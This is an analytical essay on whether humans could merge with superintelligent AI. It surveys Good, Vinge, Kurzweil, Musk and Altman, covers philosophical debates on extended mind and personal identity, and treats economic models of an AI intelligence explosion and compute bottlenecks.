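# Merging humans with superintelligent AI: whether it is physically and socially feasible, and what it would require

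## The vision of merging with AI and the argument behind it

Merging with AI means joining a human mind to an artificial intelligence so closely that the two act as one thinker. The idea belongs to transhumanism, a movement that seeks to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The best-known advocates of merging expect AI to become superintelligent, far exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They expect people to keep up by connecting their brains to it or by copying their minds into computers. Merging comes in degrees, from relying heavily on an AI assistant through a screen to replacing the whole brain with hardware. Many proposals lie in between and rely on a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, without using muscles or sense organs.

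### Brains and computers in brief

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that send signals to one another. When a neuron's inputs push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the cell's output fiber. The fiber ends at synapses, junctions where the spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, handles much of perception, language and planning, and is the part advocates of merging most want to extend. An electrode, a small electrical contact placed in or near brain tissue, can pick up the spikes of nearby neurons or pass a current that makes them fire.

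A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of eight such options takes three bits. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb draws.

### From Good to Kurzweil

The worry behind merging, that machines will leave human intelligence far behind, is older than the proposal to merge. The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its best-known passage, which Vinge (1993) quoted at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defines this as a machine that far surpasses all the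 intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

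Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the name "Singularity" for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence arrives and existing models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike Good in that passage, he saw a way for people to take part, through computer interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent. This was one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, along with AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, and biological improvement of the brain. He called work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification and suspected that it would be easier than building AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans.

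Vinge thought that a link of 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients, and that a connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. He expected that adding a fast channel alongside the brain's existing ones would be vastly harder. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer approach, but he ended up unsure. One reviewer of his draft warned of a "rather sinister elite" of enhanced individuals. Vinge also pointed out that people carry instincts from millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

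Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works on AI at Google, set dates for merging with AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge conversing by text could not tell the machine from a person. Billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, would then work in the brain's capillaries and extend human intelligence. In a set of questions and answers on the book, he also described copying the brain. Nanobots would scan it from inside, and engineers could recreate it in faster hardware. He set the Singularity at 2045.

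Nineteen years later, Kurzweil kept the same dates in *The Singularity is Nearer*. He predicts that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the 2030s, people will connect the upper ranges of the neocortex to the cloud, where layers of virtual neurons will add to the biological ones, and by 2045 this will have extended their minds many millions of times over. In an interview about the book with Science Friday, he said the 2029 milestone would probably come sooner but did not change the 2045 date.

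The meaning of "Singularity" changed between 2005 and 2024. In the 2005 answers, the merger of people and technology is "just the precursor", and the Singularity is the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for any unenhanced human to keep up with. The 2024 book describes people merging with AI and then states, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." Only the older definition allows, in principle, for the Singularity to arrive without anyone having merged with technology.

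The 2045 date comes largely from the price of computing. Kurzweil estimates that the brain has a hundred trillion connections, each handling about 200 transactions a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in total. He works with 10¹⁶ and notes that some estimates are a hundred times lower. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed how he gets from that figure to a date. He projects that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. When he wrote, the world was already spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computation. At the projected price, even that budget would buy 10²⁵ calculations per second every year, equivalent to a billion brains. He expects growth to continue until the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when his book came out in 2005.

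These calculations concern only computers and give no reason to think that anyone could connect a brain to one in the 2030s, so that date needs separate support. Kurzweil's growth estimate has also slowed. In 2005 he had computing power per dollar doubling about every year, while his 2024 book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. He still writes that the Singularity is on schedule.

### Musk and Altman

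Two technology executives took up the idea in the 2010s, and both run companies with a stake in it. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. At the company's public presentation in July 2019, he said its long-term aim was a kind of "symbiosis" with artificial intelligence. He argued that even a benign superintelligence would leave people behind, and that a high-bandwidth link would give them the option of going along with it.

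In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman reports that people in Silicon Valley like to guess the year in which humans and machines will merge, and that most of their guesses fall between 2025 and 2075. Altman himself thought the merge had begun a few years before he wrote the essay, because phones already directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. He thought it could go on to take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a very close friendship with a chatbot.

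The prediction is hard to get wrong when the definition is this broad. A person who checks a phone two hundred times a day has already merged a little, and that can be explained without a theory of superintelligence. The stronger and more interesting claim is that people can join with AI closely enough to share in what a superintelligence does.

Altman has continued to describe the merge as gradual. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (TechRadar, *We are past the event horizon*), and he has since co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company. But his public emphasis has shifted. In May 2026 he said OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this statement with the 2017 essay.

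### Three motives

Advocates want to merge with AI for three reasons. They often conflate these reasons, but each depends on different assumptions.

Some people want to merge with AI to become more capable. In an example reported in Miles's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us 'Godlike'*, Kurzweil sees the Google co-founder Larry Page coming toward him and wants to say something clever. He estimates that his neocortex has 300 million modules, and he would like a billion for the next two seconds. For someone with this motive, any improvement is worth having, even if an AI working alone would have thought of something cleverer.

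Others want to live longer. Kurzweil calls death a tragedy and describes three "bridges" past it: a health regime available now, then biotechnology, then nanotechnology and human-level AI. Kushner reports in *When Humans & Machines Merge* that Kurzweil, at 61, was taking 150 pills a day to stay alive until the later bridges were ready. Merging would contribute a backup, a stored record of the brain from which someone could restore the person. This would extend the person's life only if the restored mind were the same person, not someone else with the same memories.

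The third motive is fear that AI will leave people behind. Altman argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merge is probably the best case. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an accelerated fusion of man and machine. Kurzweil argues that AI will not compete with people because it will become an extension of them.

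This motive requires the most from the technology, because linked people must be able to compete with AI systems that have no human attached, and the link must be ready in time. Kurzweil's own sequence is awkward here because he expects superhuman AI to help engineer the interfaces, so the AI would come first and people would live alongside it unmerged for a while. His numbers also raise the question of what the brain would still contribute. He expects the nonbiological part of the mind to supply thousands of times more capacity than the biological part by the time the link exists, and later millions of times more. The brain's share would start below a thousandth and fall to less than a millionth. Kurzweil's answer in 2005 was that the machines themselves would be human, even if they were not biological.

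### The argument in seven premises

None of these writers sets out the case as a list, but their claims fit together into one:

1. AI will become superintelligent.
2. Engineers will be able to link a brain to it at a useful rate, or to copy a brain into a computer.
3. The result would still be the person who went in.
4. The human part would add something.
5. The world can supply the computing power, energy, money and research effort.
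6. Society would allow it, and people would choose it.
7. All of this could happen within decades.

If all seven premises hold, people can expect to merge with superintelligent AI, and many now alive can expect to see it. Because the conclusion depends on every premise, someone can be moderately confident in each one and still have reason to doubt the conclusion. As an illustration, someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about a 21 percent chance (0.8 to the seventh power).

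Narrower goals depend on fewer premises. Someone who only wants to live longer does not need premise 4, because a restored mind need not add anything to an AI. Vinge's amplification route does not require premise 1, since the linked humans would themselves be the superintelligence. Anyone who wants to merge to avoid falling behind needs all seven premises, including a stricter version of premise 7 in which the link must come before AI has determined the outcome on its own.

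### Three senses of "feasible"

Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Kurzweil calculates that the ultimate two-pound computer could perform 10⁴² calculations per second. Nobody knows how to build it, but as far as he can tell no law of nature rules it out. Something is technically feasible if people can build it with attainable knowledge and resources. The cochlear implant, which restores some hearing to deaf people through electrodes in the inner ear, is technically feasible because surgeons already fit it. Something is socially feasible if people are likely to permit it, pay for it and adopt it. James Friend, a professor of mechanical engineering whom Miles interviewed some years before the 2024 book, thought useful brain nanobots were two to five years away, but that approval by the US Food and Drug Administration might take a few years or might never come.

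Advocates sometimes infer the last sense directly from the first. Altman writes that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics do not prevent them. Vinge held that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because economic and military competition would defeat any ban. Kurzweil, when asked about religious and political objections, replied that people had objected to the plow. These are claims about how societies behave, so they need evidence from societies rather than from physics.

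Critics dispute different parts of the argument. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, both of whom Vinge cites, reject the idea that computers could have minds like ours, which bears on premise 1. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts premise 3. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the 2030s are too early for nanobots in the brain, so he disagrees with premises 2 and 7. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroengineer at Duke University, fears that heavy reliance on machines would reduce the variety of human behavior. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, dismisses the whole outlook as "a new religion". As for the dates, Kurzweil has put the accuracy of his own forecasts at 86 percent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

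## What counts as merging, and whether the person survives it

Musk's implants, Altman's chatbot friend and Kurzweil's brain backup all count as merging, but they do very different things to a person. It is easy to accept that someone who talks to a chatbot all day is still the same person, because their brain is intact, and hard to accept this of someone who exists only as a computer model and has no brain left.

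### Five degrees of merging

Each question in the table separates one degree from the degree above it.

| Degree | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Close use | A person relies on an outside AI through a screen or speaker | Everything still passes through the senses and muscles |
| Command implant | A device reads brain signals and turns them into commands | Do commands leave the brain without using muscles? |
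| Two-way link | AI output arrives as thought | Does the person receive ideas or memories from the AI without reading, hearing or feeling anything? |
| Gradual replacement | Devices take over from brain tissue bit by bit | Has a device taken the place of working brain tissue? |
| Full copy | A computer runs a model of the whole brain | Did the model start from a recording of the brain, with no working system in between? |

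In a 2022 article in the magazine Nautilus, the physicist Sidney Perkowitz described a clear case of a command implant. In 2019 the neurosurgeon Edward Chang laid a thin sheet of electrodes on the brain of a man whom a stroke had left unable to speak. The electrodes picked up signals from the neurons that control the mouth and larynx. After some training, the man could think of words and software displayed them on a screen.

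In 2021 a team at the University of Pittsburgh sent signals both ways between a paralyzed man's brain and a robotic arm. Electrodes in one part of his brain let him move the arm, and electrodes in another part let him feel what the robotic hand was holding. This falls short of a two-way link as the table defines it, because he received only a sensation of touch. With a full two-way link, he would find that he knew something an AI had just worked out.

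Gradual replacement and full copying are different routes that can both end with a mind running on a computer. *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes both. In gradual replacement, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next, while the brain keeps working. To make a full copy, engineers might freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the record into a computer. If this worked, the result would be a whole brain emulation, a model close enough to a particular brain to behave as that brain would. A gentler scanner might leave the brain unharmed, in which case the original and the emulation would both exist.

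### Whether a phone already counts

The table leaves open when a person and an AI become one thinker, which may not require an implant. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a mind can include things outside the skull. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape fits. If a player had an implant that turned shapes as fast as the button does, most people would call its work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head, since it does the same job.

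Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

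Clark and Chalmers describe conditions that not every notebook would meet. Otto rarely acts without checking his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically trusts what he finds. He also consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is there, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. They don't require a fast connection. They imagine a woman named Lucy whose memory has only a low-bandwidth connection to the rest of her brain, and they think she still believes whatever she can readily retrieve. If they are right, the high-bandwidth link that Musk wants might make an AI more useful, but an AI could become part of someone's mind without it.

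A phone meets some of these conditions, since the addresses that someone saved in it and always looks up there work much like Otto's notebook. A new answer from an AI assistant doesn't work that way, because the user has never seen it and has good reason to check it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people who use a language model well consult it rather than extend their minds with it, and that automatic trust is the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, then, people who carelessly accept their assistants' answers without checking them are the closest to merging with them.

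Altman had a different reason for saying that the merge had begun, namely that phones and algorithms already steer people. His examples show influence, but Clark and Chalmers require more than that for something to count as part of a person's mind. A salesman can change what a customer thinks without becoming part of the customer's mind.

Their conditions may not suit AI well, though. White, Clark and colleagues' *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (2025) found that the conditions describe smart homes poorly, because such systems learn about people and work in the background without anyone consulting them. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three other criteria: the person and the AI adapt to each other, the AI does the same job as the mental function, and the two causally affect each other. It reports that the preconditions already exist in areas such as scheduling and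 communication. Its predictions about what happens next still need to be tested in long-term studies.

The philosophers Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject this way of deciding what is part of a mind. They joke that, according to Clark, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Two things can affect each other constantly, they argue, without one being part of the other, as neurons make a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. They call assuming otherwise the "coupling-constitution fallacy". Deciding whether a notebook is part of a mind, they think, requires a theory of what makes a process mental, and they admit that psychology has no established one. Adams and Aizawa propose that mental states have meaning in themselves, whereas words on a page mean something only because people have agreed on it.

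Clark and Chalmers can reply that their argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto, not only on his constant contact with it. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they add the condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means. Someone who passes on a chatbot's mistake and then blames the chatbot would seem to fail that condition.

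Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. They pointed out that brains can handle language and recognize faces while consumer electronics cannot, but phones now do both. Their deeper claim, that brains and devices process information on different principles, could still be true. They also accept that a mind could in theory extend beyond the brain (Piredda 2017, *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*). So their objection counts against calling today's phone users merged, but it does not rule out merging in the future.

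A two-way link would make it harder for users to tell where their own thinking stopped. If an AI's output arrived as thought, they would probably trust it automatically, because nothing would mark it as coming from outside. The link would then meet the trust condition because users could not check the output. Clark and Chalmers quote a science-fiction character who unplugs himself from a computer system, finds that the time still pops into his head, and asks how he can know "what is system and what is Zhang".

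### The case for surviving

People can argue about whether a phone is part of its owner's mind without doubting that the owner is alive. Replacing or copying the brain is different. Chalmers's case that a person could survive even a full copy has four premises:

1. A machine can do everything that a brain does, part for part.
2. A machine that does this is conscious.
3. A person survives the gradual replacement of the brain.
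4. If people can survive gradual replacement, they can also survive an instant copy that destroys the original.

Chalmers assumes the first premise for the sake of argument. The second matters because if nobody is conscious after the procedure, arguably nobody has survived it. Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists, including Chalmers on this point, hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of.

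To defend the functionalist view, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain bit by bit with parts that behave exactly as the originals did. If consciousness vanished suddenly, a person's whole inner life could depend on a single neuron. If it faded, people would lose much of their experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain. Someone who thinks consciousness needs living cells can still reject that conclusion, but has to accept one of the two strange outcomes.

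*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes a test that Susan Schneider has proposed. Doctors would replace tissue in an area responsible for consciousness with a chip and see whether patients reported that something was missing. Such reports would be good evidence that the chip had failed. But their absence would not settle Chalmers's case, because a patient with a perfect replacement would say the same things whether or not any experience had been lost.

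For the third premise, Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month, so that after 100 months no biological brain remains. Daveₙ is the person after *n* months. If Dave₁ is the same person as Dave, Dave₂ is the same person as Dave₁, and so on, then Dave₁₀₀ is Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one of the 1 percent steps ended Dave's life. Chalmers can then divide that step into smaller ones until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron killed him.

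The obvious worry is that many small changes can add up to a large one. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, and Dave slowly dies over the 100 months. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain gets replaced over the years, so by the same reasoning ordinary life would seem to be a slow death too. That is a good reply to someone who thinks a person is a particular collection of atoms. It works less well against someone who thinks a person is a living brain, because Dave's surgery, unlike ordinary turnover, doesn't leave a living brain in place.

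The fourth premise comes from speeding up the surgery. If Dave survives when it takes 100 months, it is hard to see why he would not survive when it takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. An instant copy is the limit of that series. A critic can answer that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. A ship stays the same ship if carpenters replace its planks one at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for someone who doubts that people survive copying.

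### When the original is still alive

Suppose a scanner copies Dave into a computer without harming him. Chalmers calls the man who gets up from the scanner BioDave and the copy DigiDave. We would naturally say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends, which would make DigiDave someone else. Killing BioDave would not seem to turn DigiDave into Dave, so a copying process that destroys the brain looks like death followed by the creation of someone with the dead person's memories.

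Schneider uses a similar story against merging in her book *Artificial You*. She doesn't oppose enhancement in general, and she told Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* how the transhumanist vision had enthralled her as a student. *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from the book in Nautilus, retells Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to move his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he climbs out of the scanner still with the tumor, while the android takes over his legal identity.

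Schneider criticizes Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern, like the shape water makes as it flows past rocks. Jake and the android have the same pattern, but they are two people. She considers adding a rule that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. This rule correctly distinguishes Jake from the android, but it also means that nobody can survive by being scanned. It is less of a problem for gradual replacement inside the skull, since the person never jumps from one place to another. The stronger objection to gradual replacement is that a person may be a living brain.

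Defenders of copying can say that Dave survives as whoever is most closely related to him afterward, which would be BioDave if he is alive and DigiDave if he is not. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to another body. They can instead say that both are Dave, but then BioDave and DigiDave must be the same person, even while one is asleep and the other is awake.

Chalmers prefers a third reply, which draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a brain into different bodies and both halves keep working. The two resulting people have equal claims to be the original, but they cannot both be identical to the original because they are not identical to each other. Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation he called R, rather than identity. R is roughly the continuation of a person's memories, intentions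 and character, and the original has that relation to both people. Dave could likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave in the sense that matters.

This avoids the contradiction, but it leaves two people with a claim to the same house. It also offers Jake little comfort, because he still expects to die even if the android carries on with his plans.

Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. Turner and Schneider reject the idea that a mind is abstract, because minds exist in time and cause things to happen, while a program is an abstract list of instructions. A defender can reply that a *running* program also exists in time and causes things to happen. But two running copies are two separate things, so this reply does not show which of them, if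 either, is the original person.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive a close parallel, a teletransporter that destroys the person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 percent accepted or leaned toward calling this survival and 31 percent death. Among those who favored a psychological theory of identity, 67 percent chose survival and 22 percent death, compared with 12 percent and 70 percent among those who favored a biological theory. Chalmers leans toward thinking that people would survive destructive copying, but he would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that they would survive gradual replacement.

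Experiments are unlikely to end the disagreement, since a copy would sincerely claim to be the original. Turner and Schneider therefore advise people to add AI to intact brain tissue rather than replace it. They also want sellers of brain enhancements to be required to tell customers about the disagreement, much as clinics counsel patients before genetic tests.

### Which degrees put survival in doubt

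Close use and command implants leave the brain in place and do not by themselves rewrite anyone's memories or character, so they raise no doubt about whether the person survives. A two-way link raises no such doubt either if the person's psychology stays continuous, but it could if it changed someone drastically. Chalmers thinks people would survive even a complete overhaul of their minds if each stage were continuous enough with the last. But Turner and Schneider warn that radical enhancement might end a person even with the brain intact. Kurzweil's later stages, in which almost all the mind's capacity is nonbiological, would be that radical.

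Gradual replacement preserves the person only if consciousness does not need living tissue and a person is not essentially a living brain. Philosophers have settled neither question. The case for a full copy depends on the same two assumptions. It also requires either that a person can survive without an unbroken series of working stages between the brain and the computer, or that Parfit is right that being the same person is not what matters.

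## Whether AI could improve itself into superintelligence

The first premise of the argument for merging is that AI will pull far ahead of people, since otherwise nobody would need to merge to keep up. This premise combines three claims: superintelligence is possible, it will arrive through the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, and it will arrive soon. Someone can believe that superintelligence is possible without expecting an explosion, or expect an explosion but not in this century.

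### The argument and the objections to it

Good's first step is that an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself. Once such a machine exists, this is hard to dispute, because people designed it and it surpasses them. But Good also said that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which needs a further premise, since the second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third might take ten times as long to design. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or another input runs short.

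Chalmers (2010) breaks the argument into smaller steps in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a machine with at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each step holds "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is far weaker than Kurzweil's. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not say what AI, AI+ and AI++ meant. The complaint is still partly justified, because a machine can be far better than humans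 at one task and worse at another.

Chalmers supports premise 1 by pointing out that blind evolution produced human intelligence, and that the brain is a machine that engineers might one day emulate. Searle objects that a computer running a program understands nothing. This would not reassure anyone who fears being left behind, since a machine might outdo every scientist without understanding anything. Penrose goes further, because he thinks computers cannot even match what human mathematicians do. That view has become harder to maintain. Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI recently reported an AI-generated proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

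Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. The philosopher Prinz (2012) restates Chalmers's reasoning that engineers could put machines under simulated evolutionary pressure or keep adjusting their learning algorithms. This works only if the method that produced the first AI can also produce a more intelligent one. Parents can produce a human-level intelligence without knowing how to produce a greater one, and engineers who copied a brain exactly might be in the same position. Language models look more promising because developers have repeatedly improved them with more computing power, more data and better algorithms.

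The argument is weakest at premise 3. Prinz describes Chalmers as arguing by induction that an intelligence of any level can build one a level higher, so the levels keep rising. But this assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers thought that denying this assumption was the most promising way to resist his argument, and in his 2012 reply to commentators he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it. Thorstad (2022) later attacked the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that they were scientifically implausible and that Chalmers had not defended them adequately.

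### When growth accelerates

Economists have a standard model for this disagreement. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much. Let R be the amount of research going on. Then

dA/dt ∝ R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when research increases. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and lower if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software gets better. If β is 0, a constant research effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same effort adds a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

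While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β + λ)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β. The table shows a case on each side of this threshold, assuming the first doubling of A takes a year.

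| Doubling of A | Above the threshold (λ = 1, β = 0.5) | Below it (λ = 0.5, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 24 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 48 months |
| All of the first ten | 3.3 years | 75 years |

In both cases, AI does all the research and better AI feeds back into that research, but a thousandfold improvement takes about three years in one case and a human lifetime in the other. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. If λ and β were equal, every doubling would take 12 months.

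In the case above the threshold, the formula reaches infinity after 41 months. No real software could do this, because every task requires some minimum amount of computing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore makes the size of an explosion depend on how much automation speeds up research at the start, how much progress later research yields, and how far software is from its limits.

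Historical evidence partly supports Thorstad's suspicion of the growth assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate. This shows that β is above zero in those industries, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, concluded from the available evidence in its 2025 analysis *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome the diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. The estimates behind such conclusions vary with the kind of software that researchers measure, so they show that an explosion is plausible but not that it is likely.

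Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two feedback loops besides software improvement in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note they call rough. In one, AI improves chip technology, and in the other, it helps produce more chips. These loops could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone stopped accelerating it, although building factories takes longer than rewriting software.

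### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

In the model so far, software improves through thinking alone. Real AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. If a million AIs doing research shared the chips that a thousand people use now, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers. If labs respond by using 2 percent more chips per researcher, σ is 2. Taxis and taxi drivers have a σ near zero, since extra drivers without cars carry no passengers. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what an explosion would require if the supply of chips stayed fixed. In the symbols used above, with γ (gamma) for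 the weight of chips in research, the conditions are these:

| σ | Effect of scarce chips | Growth accelerates if |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | More thinking can make up for them | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | They weaken the feedback | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | They cap the total research effort | β < 0 |

When σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then set one off without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

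The middle condition can also reverse the result of the earlier example. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, growth accelerates only if thinking has more than half the weight in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a weight of 0.7, which would be enough, based on American data showing that labor accounts for about 70 percent of research spending. But AI labs spend unusually heavily on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training AI models, and with a weight of a third, growth does not accelerate.

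Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their resources between chips and staff from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they measured chips by raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58, which means researchers and chips could easily replace each other. When they measured chips by how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for taxis and drivers.

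Both answers come from the same shift in spending. Over the decade, labs spent a shrinking share of their money on wages and a growing share on chips. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and when people spend a larger share on something that is getting cheaper, they are probably using it to replace something else. But models grew so fast that one experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages. If labs spent a larger share on the computing power for experiments even as each experiment became more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

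Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right, and their data are limited. They had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used to train finished models. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, which they admit could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The results would still hold if the true ratio were different but constant, though they might not if it changed over the years.

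Defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis can reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. That helps if small experiments are informative, but not if researchers must test ideas at the scale of the largest models. The same algorithms increase the effective scale of those models, so labs can't run any more experiments at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (about 2.5 times a year) than for small ones (about 1.5 times), so some new algorithms may help only once a lab has more chips to train with.

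People could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that must all be done, some of which only humans can do. Running more copies of an AI speeds up the tasks it can handle, but the human-only tasks soon limit overall progress. Progress then depends on AI learning to do more kinds of task, and a lab gains less from running the same AI more cheaply.

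### Measurements of AI doing AI research

Until recently, this debate was about exponents that nobody could measure. In 2026, AI companies began publishing data on how much of their own research AI does. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an index that rates Claude's role in the company's research. By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of tasks in the index, but completed none of them autonomously.

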